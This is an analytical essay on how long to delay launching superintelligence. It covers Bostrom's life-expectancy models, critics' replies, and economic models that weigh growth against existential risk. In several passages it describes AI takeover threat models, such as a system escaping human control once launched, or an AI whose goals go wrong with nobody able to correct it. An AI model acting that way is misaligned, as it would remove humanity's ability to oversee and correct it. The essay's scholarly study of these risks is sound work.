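In the simplest model, humanity either launches superintelligence immediately or never does. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age (a little over 30). With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine would hold everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If a launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

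(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The threshold is much lower if AI does less for longevity. If it added only 20 years, perhaps because it cured many diseases but not ageing, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent. It would rise to 67 percent if life after AI were also twice as good.

One reader took the paper to mean that a 97 percent chance of extinction is acceptable. Bostrom answered that the model shows only what would raise life expectancy, and that it leaves out too much to show what people should accept. For example, it leaves out the option of launching later.

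### How long to wait

Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people keep dying in the meantime. Suppose the chance of catastrophe at launch is 20 percent, and research cuts it by a tenth each year. Waiting a year then lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. But about 2.5 percent of people die during that year, and a launch today would have had an 80 percent chance of saving them, so the wait also reduces the average person's chance of survival by about 2 points. The gain and the loss almost cancel, and the best delay is eight months.

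In general, Bostrom's formula amounts to launching as soon as the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + k)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400), and k measures how fast research shrinks the risk. For a yearly cut of 10 percent, k is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. The table shows this launch level for several rates of progress, followed by the waits that result.

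| Yearly cut in risk | Launch once risk is | Wait if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow and very fast progress both favour an early launch. If research cuts the risk by only 1 percent a year, a world facing a 50 percent chance of extinction should launch today, because a year's wait would remove half a point of risk and cost more than a point in ordinary deaths. If research halves the risk every year, nobody needs to wait long. Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow but not negligible. (For a starting risk of 95 percent and a yearly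 cut of 1 percent, the paper prints a wait of 14.3 years, but its formula gives about 31.)

In the model, a launch after a short wait can still be dangerous. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the launch comes when the chance of killing everyone is 19 percent, whether the risk began at 20 percent or 80.

### Impatience, better lives and diminishing value

The basic model values a year lived in 3000 as much as one lived next year. Many people care less about the distant future, so Bostrom also tries discounting future years by 3 percent a year. That makes a 1,400-year life worth about 33 years and a 40-year life worth about 18. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97 percent to about 44 percent, and people who can choose the date become more willing to wait.

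Superintelligence might also make life better. If a year after it arrives is worth two years now, a higher discount rate becomes a reason to launch sooner. With a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is 6.7 years at a discount rate of 3 percent and 5.7 years at 5 percent. Without the improvement in quality of life, the higher rate would lengthen the wait from 11.3 years to 12.5. However much better life becomes, the best wait at the 3 percent rate never drops below about 3.6 years, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

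Most people also wouldn't consider a life 35 times as long to be 35 times as valuable. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. He therefore gives each extra year less value than the one before, at a rate taken from research on health choices. Before discounting, a life 35 times as long is then worth about 14 times as much.

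The next table adds these changes one after another.

| Starting risk and yearly cut | Basic model | With 3% discounting | And life twice as good | And diminishing value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, cut by 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 20%, cut by 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
| 50%, cut by 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50%, cut by 1% | None | 29.1 years | None | 4.4 years |
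| 80%, cut by 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |

These choices about values barely matter when research cuts the risk quickly, but they can move the best launch date from today to 29 years from now when research is slow. Even under the fullest version, launching on the best date still carries enormous risk, such as a 21 percent chance of extinction in the middle row.

That may be because the allowance for diminishing value is rather small. Someone with these preferences and no discounting would turn down the coin flip but accept a 40 percent chance of dying today to double their remaining years. Few people seem likely to take that gamble.

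### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In the models so far, safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom expects the fastest progress to come just after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he doesn't distinguish sharply from superintelligence, because researchers can then study the actual system instead of weaker ones, test it in confinement and use its help. In his illustration, the risk shrinks at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the five years after that and 2 percent from then on.

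Suppose AGI is five years away, research cuts the risk by 5 percent a year until then, and the risk today is 50 percent. The risk falls to about 39 percent by the time AGI exists, to 27 percent after the first 0.3 years of a pause, and to 20 percent a year later. Under the model, the best time to launch is then, 1.3 years into the pause. The best pause is about nine months if today's risk is 20 percent, and less than four months if it is 5 percent.

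These answers mostly reflect the assumed timetable. Pauses of 0.3 and 1.3 years recur often in Bostrom's results because he assumes that rapid progress slows at those points. If the rapid progress lasted longer, many of the pauses would be longer too.

If people can also choose how soon AGI arrives, the best choice in the model is often to hurry. In the five-year example, they would build it immediately and still pause for 1.3 years before launching it. The launch would carry a risk of about 26 percent instead of 20, but it would come five years sooner. Bostrom sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to AGI and then being ready to slow down before deploying it widely.

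This works only if developers can pause after reaching AGI. Bostrom estimates that the leading developer is a few months ahead, so a company that paused alone for 1.3 years would lose its lead. If people in the example rushed to AGI and then found that they couldn't pause, they would launch at a 50 percent risk, compared with 39 percent if they had proceeded at the ordinary pace and launched without a pause. Anyone who isn't confident that developers will pause therefore has much less reason to hurry them.

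A pause of fixed length also does not adjust to what people learn during it. In another version, researchers run a safety test each time they cut the risk by a further fifth. The test fails with a probability equal to the current risk, so a system with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. At the start, the people in charge have no idea which of seven risk levels, from 1 to 99 percent, they face.

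In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away and research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year until then. Testing lengthens the average pause in this scenario from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 percent to 11.5 percent. In a scenario where AGI already exists, testing shortens the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2, and the average risk rises slightly because people launch early when the tests go well. Both scenarios assume that people will act on bad test results.

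### Who gains from hurrying

All these waits are for an average person with 40 years left. In the basic model, if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, somebody with 10 years left should want to wait about four months, and somebody with 60 years left almost 13 years. People who are poor or in pain also have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom concludes that if a policy gives extra weight to the worst off, the launch should come sooner than the averages suggest, but he doesn't estimate how much sooner.

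Bostrom considers one view of fairness that favours a later date. On this view, a life is full after perhaps 70 years, and further years add little. An 80-year-old would then gain little from superintelligence, while a child could lose sixty years to it. Bostrom thinks this view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. So very old people do value staying alive, even in poor health, though no one knows whether they would still value it at 900.

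### Would people really live to 1,400?

In November 2026 Bostrom publicly repeated the claim, giving a range of 1,200 to 1,400 years. According to IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026), he stressed that the estimate is hypothetical, assumes an end to deaths from ageing and has no clinical evidence to support it. Using 1,200 instead of 1,400 leaves the threshold for launching now rather than never at about 97 percent.

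A bigger uncertainty is whether AI would bring rejuvenation at all. Even the mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, a hostile reply to the paper, thinks the prospects look excellent if people manage to build an aligned superintelligence. But a successful launch might still leave people with only their 40 years. If every year of life counts equally, launching is worth up to a 77 percent risk of extinction when success has a 10 percent chance of bringing rejuvenation, and up to a 25 percent risk when that chance is 1 percent. With a 3 percent discount rate, those limits fall to about 7 percent and 0.8 percent. The limits are the same if success is certain to bring rejuvenation but only one person in ten, or one in a hundred, gets it.

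So people who discount the future would take the gamble only if they were fairly confident about life extension, while people who count every year equally would take it with very little confidence. The second result is uncomfortable, and a critic on the forum where Bostrom posted the paper objected that earlier generations, reasoning this way, would have staked everything on very slim chances of immortality.

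Even if clinical trials were so slow that every treatment took ten years to reach patients, each year of delay in AI would still make patients wait a year longer. The delay would do no harm only if something else held up the treatments, such as a reform of drug regulation that would happen on the same date either way.

Treatments for ageing might also arrive without superintelligence, and people alive today would then lose much less by waiting. Bostrom considers an extreme case in which death rates fall to 1 in 1,400 a year as soon as AGI exists, before anyone deploys it. In the five-year example with a starting risk of 50 percent, the best pause then lengthens from 1.3 years to 6.3. Another forum critic objected that the paper treats this as a side case and never estimates how likely it is over the next few decades.

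Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine or cryonics, the preservation of bodies in the hope of reviving them later, would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile. But he noted that longevity research has been slow so far and that very few people sign up for cryonics. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed up longevity medicine, which is another reason to place any pause as late as possible.

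### Barnett on the far future

Bostrom leaves out future generations to study one moral view at a time. Barnett gives them little weight because he doubts that anyone can foresee how AI policy will affect them. Bostrom's 2003 argument relied on the more than 10²³ lives that a civilization spread through space could support. Barnett accepts that reasoning for an asteroid, which might leave a dead planet, but not for AI, which could settle space in humanity's place. Barnett therefore weighs AI's threat to the 8 billion people alive today against what it could do for them.

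Barnett also argues that the danger and the benefit come from the same abilities. In Yudkowsky's extinction scenario, for example, AI quickly develops molecular machines at least as sophisticated as living cells, and machines like that could cure ageing. That is a fair reply to anyone who expects AI to produce superhuman weapons but only modest medicine. Curing ageing could still be harder than engineering a disease that works once, though, because the treatment has to keep a body healthy for centuries.

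Barnett says future generations count in favour of delay only if someone can show that it would have a permanent and predictable effect on the far future, which nobody would believe of a housing policy. But the effects of a housing policy fade because later people can change it, and an extinction would leave nobody to change anything. If everyone dies in 2035, we can expect there to be no people in 2135, even if we know nothing about the next billion years. Barnett's doubts are more persuasive about how good the far future would be, or whether a delay would lower the risk at all.

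Barnett knows of no case where slowing down before a momentous change clearly proved wise, and doubts that Britain should have industrialised more cautiously. The comparison is of limited use because steam engines did not threaten to kill everyone, as advanced AI might. Barnett also estimates in the essay that a ten-year delay would cause nearly a billion deaths. That figure is high, since about 620 million people die from all causes in a decade at the current rate.

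Barnett argues that technologies become safe through wide use, which is a reason not to stop AI. A commenter argued that it is also a reason not to accelerate AI, because people need time to learn from that use, and they have less time when the technology changes faster.

### Children, strangers and consent

People also care about one another's lives, but Bostrom thinks this concern roughly cancels out. Grandparents might accept a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, while grandchildren might want an earlier one to save their grandparents. Häggström objects that this covers only people who are already alive. Someone who hopes for great-grandchildren, or wants humanity to go on, has a reason to wait that the models don't include. Bostrom concedes that the wish for the world to survive needs a separate analysis, which he has postponed and may never write.

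Even a modest concern for later generations can justify a much longer delay. If the risk starts at 50 percent and research cuts it by 5 percent of its current level each year, people who care only about their own lifespans launch after about 9 years, at a risk of 32 percent. One forum commenter proposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might live after them. In the basic model, they could then wait about 22 years, and the risk would fall to 16 percent.

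Another objection compares two deals. In the first, there is a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and a 3 percent chance that everyone lives 1,400 years. In the second, somebody kills 97 percent of people and gives the rest 1,400 years. The deals are equivalent if only expected years of life count, but nearly everyone would call the killing monstrous, even though humanity could recover from it.

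Bostrom answered that killing people at random may differ morally from allowing technology to proceed, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. Both replies are reasonable, but they depend on moral considerations that his models leave out.

Some critics thought that no decent society should reason from a person-affecting view. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse it as the whole truth, but that it might be part of a more plausible view. He added that philosophers routinely work out what a theory implies without adopting it. He also argued that governments come closer to it than to an impersonal view, since they spend far more on present citizens than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste. The critics pointed out that caring less about future people is very different from not minding whether any exist.

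Häggström suspects that people will overlook the caveats, which let Bostrom deny that he is recommending anything while his calculations encourage people in power to rush. Bostrom does say that the paper implies no particular policy by itself. He treats the launch date as something that can be chosen, though nobody controls it and a badly designed pause could backfire in many ways. He also leaves out what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as whether digital minds have moral status, and the worst outcome he models is death. Several readers thought that AI could produce something worse, such as a few people using it to dominate everyone else forever.

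Finally, Häggström argues that, at the very least, a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. Häggström expects that most people would refuse to accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. That is a guess, and people who refused might do so because they doubt that they would live that long.

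When a similar complaint came up on the forum, Bostrom replied that working out the odds of an operation helps the patient decide and doesn't take the decision away. But each surgical patient can choose a date, whereas superintelligence would affect everyone at the same time, whether they would prefer to go ahead in four months or wait 13 years.

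## How speed changes the long-run risk of extinction

People who consider only those now alive often have good reason to hurry. Counting future generations at first seems to make delay far worse. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, humanity loses more than 10 trillion possible lives for every second it delays settling them.

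Bostrom concluded that safety matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1 percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so he estimated that cutting extinction risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. A bigger future doesn't strengthen the case for haste, because extinction would destroy that future too.

This favours caution only if going slowly makes extinction less likely. With a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, a ten-year delay lowers the chance of survival by about one percentage point, which by the same reckoning is as bad as losing 10 million years. A longtermist who wants AI sooner should therefore base the argument on this added risk rather than on the lost decade.

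### Passing through danger faster

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives the most developed argument that speed lowers the risk. In its simplest model, the yearly chance of a man-made catastrophe, δ(*A*), depends only on the level of technology, *A*. Adding up this yearly risk over all future years gives the cumulative risk, *X*, and the chance that civilization never suffers such a catastrophe is e^(−*X*). That chance is about 90 percent when *X* is 0.1 and about 37 percent when *X* is 1.

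Now add up the risk by level of technology instead of by year. The time a civilization spends at each level is one divided by the speed at which technology is advancing, dA/dt, so

X = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (dA/dt) dA

If technology advances twice as fast, civilization spends half as long at each level of technology and runs half the risk there. Suppose humanity has to get through a dangerous period of development that would take 100 years at today's pace, with a 0.5 percent risk of extinction each year. It would have a 61 percent chance of surviving. At twice the pace, the period would last 50 years and the chance would rise to 78 percent.

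The acceleration brings people to the most dangerous technologies sooner, but also gets them past those technologies sooner. It might look like a mistake to the people living through it, because they see the yearly risk go up. Someone who cares mainly about the next twenty years could therefore prefer to go slowly, while a longtermist should want to speed up. These preferences tend to reverse on a person-affecting view that allows for life extension.

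The argument works only if the danger eventually fades. If every later level of technology is at least as dangerous as today's, the cumulative risk is infinite and a temporary burst of speed can't prevent catastrophe. If technology stops advancing, the yearly risk never changes, and catastrophe is again inevitable. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine resetting the world to 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and with enough resets, one of those standoffs would presumably go wrong.

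In a forum discussion, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a commenter objected that stagnation could be better if the risk of extinction is low today but would peak very high with further growth. A civilization that stagnates at a risk of 0.01 percent a year lasts 10,000 years on average. If growing instead means a 50 percent chance of dying out this century and a 50 percent chance of lasting a billion years, a longtermist should choose growth, but most other people would probably take the 10,000 years.

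### Why the danger might fade

Technology seems to have made the world more dangerous so far, so the hope that it will become safer needs some support. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that people will spend more on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption, such as a third car, adds less to their lives while staying alive becomes worth more. In their second model, a government can give up some consumption each year to reduce the risk. At first it gives up nothing, and the yearly risk rises with technology. Later it gives up more and more, and the risk falls. They call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution.

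How strongly people turn to safety depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. If it is higher, each doubling adds less than the last, and well-being approaches an upper limit. In the model, humanity can survive for ever only if γ is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, in line with standard estimates.

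Their simulation starts in 1949 and sets today's risk at 0.1 percent a year. The risk peaks in about 2049, and the chance of surviving from now on is roughly 65 percent. With these values, the yearly risk eventually falls by only 0.4 percent of its level each year, so halving it takes more than 170 years.

They also calculate that if all technology jumped ten years ahead today, the chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. A ten-year freeze on all technology would lower it by about the same amount. An AI pause would freeze much less than that, so on these numbers it would have to cut the risk from AI by only about one percentage point to offset a decade's delay.

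A lasting slowdown is much worse. With the values in the simulation, humanity survives only if technology grows faster than the fifth power of time, so it has to improve more than 32-fold each time the elapsed time doubles. If the number of researchers stayed constant and ideas got harder to find at the rate Jones considers plausible (β = 3), technology would improve by only about 26 percent per doubling. Growth would never quite reach zero, but the catastrophe would still come eventually. This is probably the strongest longtermist reason to worry about premise 1, and it supports preventing permanent stagnation much more than it supports speeding progress up by a few years.

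Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, lists some evidence that people buy more safety as they get richer. Health's share of research spending has been rising, and the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules has gone up sharply since 1970. But someone who pays for a heart operation gets the whole benefit, while a country that pays to prevent human extinction gets only a small part of it. Spending to prevent extinction could therefore lag far behind spending on heart operations.

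### When speed raises the risk

The result so far assumes that safety speeds up as much as danger does. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show what can happen if it doesn't, with an example where safety measures improve on a fixed timetable. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 1 percent and rises in proportion to dangerous technology, which grows with the square root of time. Safety measures divide the risk by the square of time, counting this year as year 1. Civilization then has a 98 percent chance of lasting forever. If technology instead grows with time to the power of 1.5 and the safety timetable stays the same, the chance of lasting a thousand years is about 54 percent, and the chance of lasting forever is zero.

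Some dangers come from developing a technology rather than from living with it. An experiment that might destroy the world is equally dangerous in 2030 and 2040, so doing it sooner doesn't reduce the risk. To allow for this, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the yearly risk rise with the speed of progress to the power ζ (zeta). If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk but halves the number of years, so the total stays the same. If ζ is 2, perhaps because people make more mistakes when they run several risky experiments at once, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly risk and doubles the total. For risks of this kind, the safest course is to stop development altogether.

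Once a sensible government starts giving up consumption for safety, the cutoff rises above 1, because faster progress gives it a reason to spend more. With the values in the simulation, a brief acceleration after about 2049 lowers the total risk as long as ζ is below 5. Before then, the government spends nothing on safety and the cutoff is still 1. The higher cutoff depends on safety measures that cover many experiments at once, such as testing sewage for new viruses, rather than protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that other plausible models would probably give a different answer.

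They also assume that governments choose well, and accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result. Their argument does not support less regulation. Growth makes humanity safer in their model largely because it "hastens the day when regulation is severe", and they distance themselves from Andreessen's manifesto on this point.

Enthusiasts have claimed more than the paper shows. *AI acceleration*, from Faster, please!, compares progress to climbing a ladder, and argues that if safe AI takes ten steps, climbing them in five years instead of twenty means less time exposed to danger. This is true if the danger depends on how long we spend on each step, but if it comes from taking the step, the total risk is the same at either speed.

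Trammell and Aschenbrenner's revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) concludes that the growth rate that minimizes total risk "is typically positive and may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a post on a business site, infers that slowing technology usually makes civilization more likely to fail. But the safest rate could be positive and still be well below the present one, especially for a single technology such as AI.

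### How long to wait for AI

If the main danger from AI comes once, when people launch it, and the risk falls while researchers prepare, a simple rule gives the best date. Let r(t) be the chance of catastrophe if the launch comes after *t* years, and *b* the yearly background risk, which a successful launch is supposed to end. Humanity has to survive the wait and then the launch, so its chance of survival is

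e^(−bt) × (1 − r(t))

This is highest when

−r′(t) = b(1 − r)

The left side is how much waiting a little longer lowers the launch risk. The right side is the risk that waiting adds, which is the background risk multiplied by the chance that the launch would have succeeded. People should wait while the left side is larger and launch when the two are equal.

Suppose the launch risk is 20 percent today and shrinks at a rate of 10 percent a year, so that r = 0.2·e^(−0.1t). Then −r′ is 0.1r, and the rule is to launch once r has fallen to b/(0.1 + b). With a background risk b of 0.1 percent, this threshold is about 1 percent, which r reaches after 30 years. With a background risk of 1 percent, the threshold is about 9 percent, reached after 8 years.

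Launching today gives humanity an 80 percent chance of survival. Waiting raises that to 96 percent in the first case, but only to 84 percent in the second. Waiting too long can be worse than not waiting, since a 30-year wait would lower the chance to 73 percent if the background risk were really 1 percent.

The table gives the best wait for other values, always starting from a launch risk of 20 percent.

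| Rate at which the launch risk shrinks | Background risk 0.03% a year | 0.1% a year | 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 193 years | 79 years | None |
| 10% a year | 42 years | 30 years | 8 years |
| 50% a year | 12 years | 9 years | 5 years |

With nearly the same launch risk and rate of research, the best wait in Bostrom's 2026 model was only eight months. The two rules have the same form but use different yearly risks of waiting. For people who count only their own lives, that risk is the 2.5 percent of them who die each year, while the background risk to humanity's survival may be 25 times smaller.

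The simulation's background risk of 0.1 percent a year matches a figure that economists often borrow from the 2007 Stern review of climate change. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at about one in six, with ten percentage points of that from AI. The non-AI risk is then roughly 0.09 percent a year. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average forecast was 5 percent, with about three points from AI, so the non-AI risk is around 0.03 percent a year. A background risk of 1 percent a year would mean a 52 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100 even without AI, and few forecasters put the risk that high. If these estimates are roughly right, background risk alone is a weak reason to launch within the next decade.

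The waits depend on research continuing to make AI safer. If research could never remove half of the 20 percent risk, the best wait would fall from 30 years to 24 with the lower background risk, and from 8 years to 2 with the higher one.

AI might also fail to end the background risk. If AI removed only half of that risk, only that half would count in the rule, and it would be best to wait longer. If AI made other dangers worse, for example by making biological weapons easier to build, a high background risk would be no reason to hurry.

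### How much risk is growth worth?

All of this treats survival as the only goal. Economists have asked how much risk people should accept for higher living standards, and Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, gives a simple way to calculate it. In his example, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent but brings a 1 percent chance of ending the world. Americans' willingness to pay for safety suggests that they value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. The expected loss from another year of AI is therefore 1 percent of six years' consumption, or 6 percent of one year's consumption. The gain is 10 percent, so in this example another year of AI is worth the risk.

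As people get richer, the value they place on a year of life rises relative to their consumption. Once it reaches ten times their consumption, the loss equals the gain and they should stop. The table shows when that happens.

| γ | Years of AI | Consumption rises to | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

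If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the loss is 12 percent from the start and people should never use the AI, whichever of these values γ has. Jones says both risks are "completely made up". They are useful mainly for showing how much the answer depends on a difference of one percentage point that nobody can measure.

If γ is 2 or more, people are very cautious, even about a singularity that delivers infinite consumption. With Jones's figures and a γ of 2, the average American already has six-sevenths of the greatest well-being that consumption can give, so infinite consumption would justify a one-off extinction risk of at most about 14 percent. For someone who consumes half as much, the limit would be about 29 percent, which fits Jones's remark that poorer people should be more willing to gamble.

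By the same figures, people alive now would lose at most one-seventh of their possible well-being if living standards stagnated permanently at today's American average. But Jones finds that mortality-reducing AI can make large extinction risks acceptable even when γ is high, because extra years of life don't lose value as extra consumption does. The argument that acceleration benefits people alive today is therefore much stronger when it rests on medicine than on growth.

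Jones's model assumes that each unit of progress carries the same risk at any speed (in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's terms, ζ is 1), so it can help people decide where to stop but not whether to go slowly. It leaves out the main reason most people want to slow down, which is that researchers could use the extra time to make the next unit safer.

Growiec and Prettner reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They split the chance of an AI catastrophe, often called p(doom), into four questions: whether transformative AI will arrive, whether it will take over the most important decisions, whether its goals will be wrong from the start, and, if they are right at first, whether they will go wrong later with nobody able to correct them. Answering 50 percent to each question gives a 12.5 percent chance of catastrophe from goals that are wrong from the start and 6.25 percent from goals that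 go wrong later, or about 19 percent in total.

They then compare futures with and without an AI takeover, for values of γ between 0.7 and 2 and discount rates between 0.2 and 5 percent a year. When γ is above 1, a government acting for everyone would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, and might forgo transformative AI unless it could remove the risk completely. When γ is 1 or below, well-being can rise without limit, so the abundance that AI might bring can outweigh the chance of extinction, though the government would still pay a lot for safety.

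Growiec and Prettner's alternative to a takeover is an economy that grows by 1.75 percent a year forever, with no risk of extinction. An accelerationist will notice that this assumes premise 1 is false and that there is no background risk. Adding stagnation probably wouldn't change their answer much when γ is 2, for the same reason that infinite wealth adds so little in Jones's model. Adding background risk could matter more, because the alternative to a takeover would then carry a risk of extinction too.

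Clancy examines the same trade-off for science as a whole, weighing its benefits against the danger that better biology will let more people make deadly viruses. A dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Faster science would still be worthwhile unless the new dangers raised yearly mortality by about 0.15 percentage points, or 12 million deaths a year in today's population. Forecasts of the increase are well below that.

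The answer changes once Clancy includes the risk that civilization ends. He takes his forecasts from a tournament in which 170 people, half experts and half superforecasters, debated long-run risks. The experts' estimates imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' estimates do. In one version of the model, using the experts' figures makes speeding up science a mistake for anyone who values the long-run future at more than 100 years of present well-being.

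Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. On their figures, faster science would be a mistake only if the value of the future were above a very high threshold. If the threshold is inversely proportional to the risk, it would be around 14,000 years. That is far longer than most governments plan for, but tiny compared with Bostrom's billions of years. Longtermists could therefore oppose faster science even on the lower forecast, unless it also shortened the dangerous period or prevented some other catastrophe.

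### Does AI fit these models?

AI could bring both kinds of risk. A system that escapes human control as soon as people launch it is a transition risk. Criminals who use AI to design viruses are a risk for as long as attack remains easier than defence, and here Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument for moving on quickly has some force. A risk can also have features of both kinds. Growiec and Prettner describe an AI that starts out with good goals and goes wrong decades later, when its side effects mount up and its goals no longer change. Then a successful launch doesn't end the danger, and people can't use their greater wealth to buy more safety because they no longer make the decisions.

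The order in which technologies arrive may matter more than their average speed. Clancy describes grants that speed up biology without changing the pace of AI. If AI would provide a defence against engineered viruses in 2040, and faster biology brought those viruses forward from 2038 to 2033, the dangerous period would grow from two years to seven. This could be a reason to speed up AI and slow some biology, though AI may also make the viruses easier to design.

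The mathematician John von Neumann predicted in 1955 that any separation of useful from harmful technologies would probably break down within a decade. Clancy replies that if transformative AI is close, several years of separation could be quite valuable.

The case for speed in the models that favour it also depends on safety research accelerating almost as much as AI development. Suppose transformative AI is nine years away at the normal pace, the launch risk would be 50 percent today, and each year's worth of safety research reduces that risk at a rate of 10 percent. After nine years, the launch risk is about 20 percent. If everything goes three times as fast, AI arrives in three years at the same 20 percent risk, and humanity avoids six years of background risk, or 0.6 percent. But if safety research goes only one and a half times as fast, the launch risk is 32 percent. For the acceleration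 to lower total risk, safety research would have to go at least 2.9 times as fast.

AI probably can't speed up much of the work needed to make AI safe. It can write code for a safety experiment as quickly as for any other, but people also need time to watch how systems behave in use and to agree on what to do about it. Competition also affects the risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) found that giving each competing company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but raises the risk in some conditions and lowers it in others. Whether an earlier arrival comes with more or less risk can therefore depend on how companies divide their resources between developing AGI and making it safe.

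Governments don't behave much like the wise planner in the models. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on AI risk is justified in most scenarios, even if people place no value on future generations. For the United States alone, that would be roughly $300 billion a year. Ord estimated that the whole world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on existential risks of every kind. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure is much too low, partly because it leaves out the cost of regulation, but the true figure would have to be thousands of times higher to reach $300 billion.

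Getting richer might not reduce the risk of extinction. A commenter in the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argued that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, a fear that doesn't go away when consumption rises. The United States and the Soviet Union both grew much richer during the Cold War while they built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. If AI companies and governments are in a similar race, faster growth gives them more money for both safety and racing, and an agreement between rivals would reduce the danger more than another decade of growth.

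## Whether a stagnant civilization could recover

People who put AI risk first reply that later generations can try to restart growth if it stops, but nobody gets a second attempt if AI kills everyone or takes permanent control. In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said of human extinction, "We're not coming back from that," and described an AI takeover as a possible "indefinite loss of value".

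Keeping options open can be valuable when one outcome is irreversible. Suppose each new AI design has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and ten years of tests would show for certain whether a given design is deadly. If people launch the first design untested, humanity has an 80 percent chance of survival. If they test each design and launch the first one that passes, the chance is about 99 percent, even with a 0.1 percent annual risk of extinction from other causes. The gain comes entirely from what people learn, since waiting ten years without learning anything would lower the chance of survival from 80 percent to 79.

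Delaying AI preserves the option to build it later only if people can still build it then. If the economy shrinks until nobody can make advanced chips, people won't be able to use the results of tests done during the delay. The argument for delay therefore depends on how likely a stagnant civilization is to recover before something destroys it.

### Two competing chances

Let *a* be the yearly chance that growth restarts and *b* the yearly chance of extinction. If both stay constant, the chance that growth restarts first is

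a ÷ (a + b)

If a stagnant civilization has a 1 percent chance of restarting growth each year and a 0.1 percent chance of going extinct, growth restarts first about 91 percent of the time, and the stagnation lasts 91 years on average. If restarting is ten times less likely, the two outcomes are equally likely to come first, and the stagnation lasts 500 years on average.

| Yearly chance that growth restarts | Extinction risk 0.03% a year | 0.1% a year | 1% a year |
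|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 91% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 77% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 25% | 9% | 1% |

The philosopher Christian Tarsney uses a related idea in a model of how long our influence on the future lasts. Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry explain that the model's results depend heavily on the chance of outside events, good or bad, that reset the world.

Uncertainty about the restart chance makes recovery less likely than the average restart chance suggests. If 1 percent and 0.01 percent are equally plausible, recovery is 91 percent likely in the first case and 9 percent in the second, so overall it is 50 percent likely. Averaging the two restart chances first, to about 0.5 percent, would give 83 percent, which is too high.

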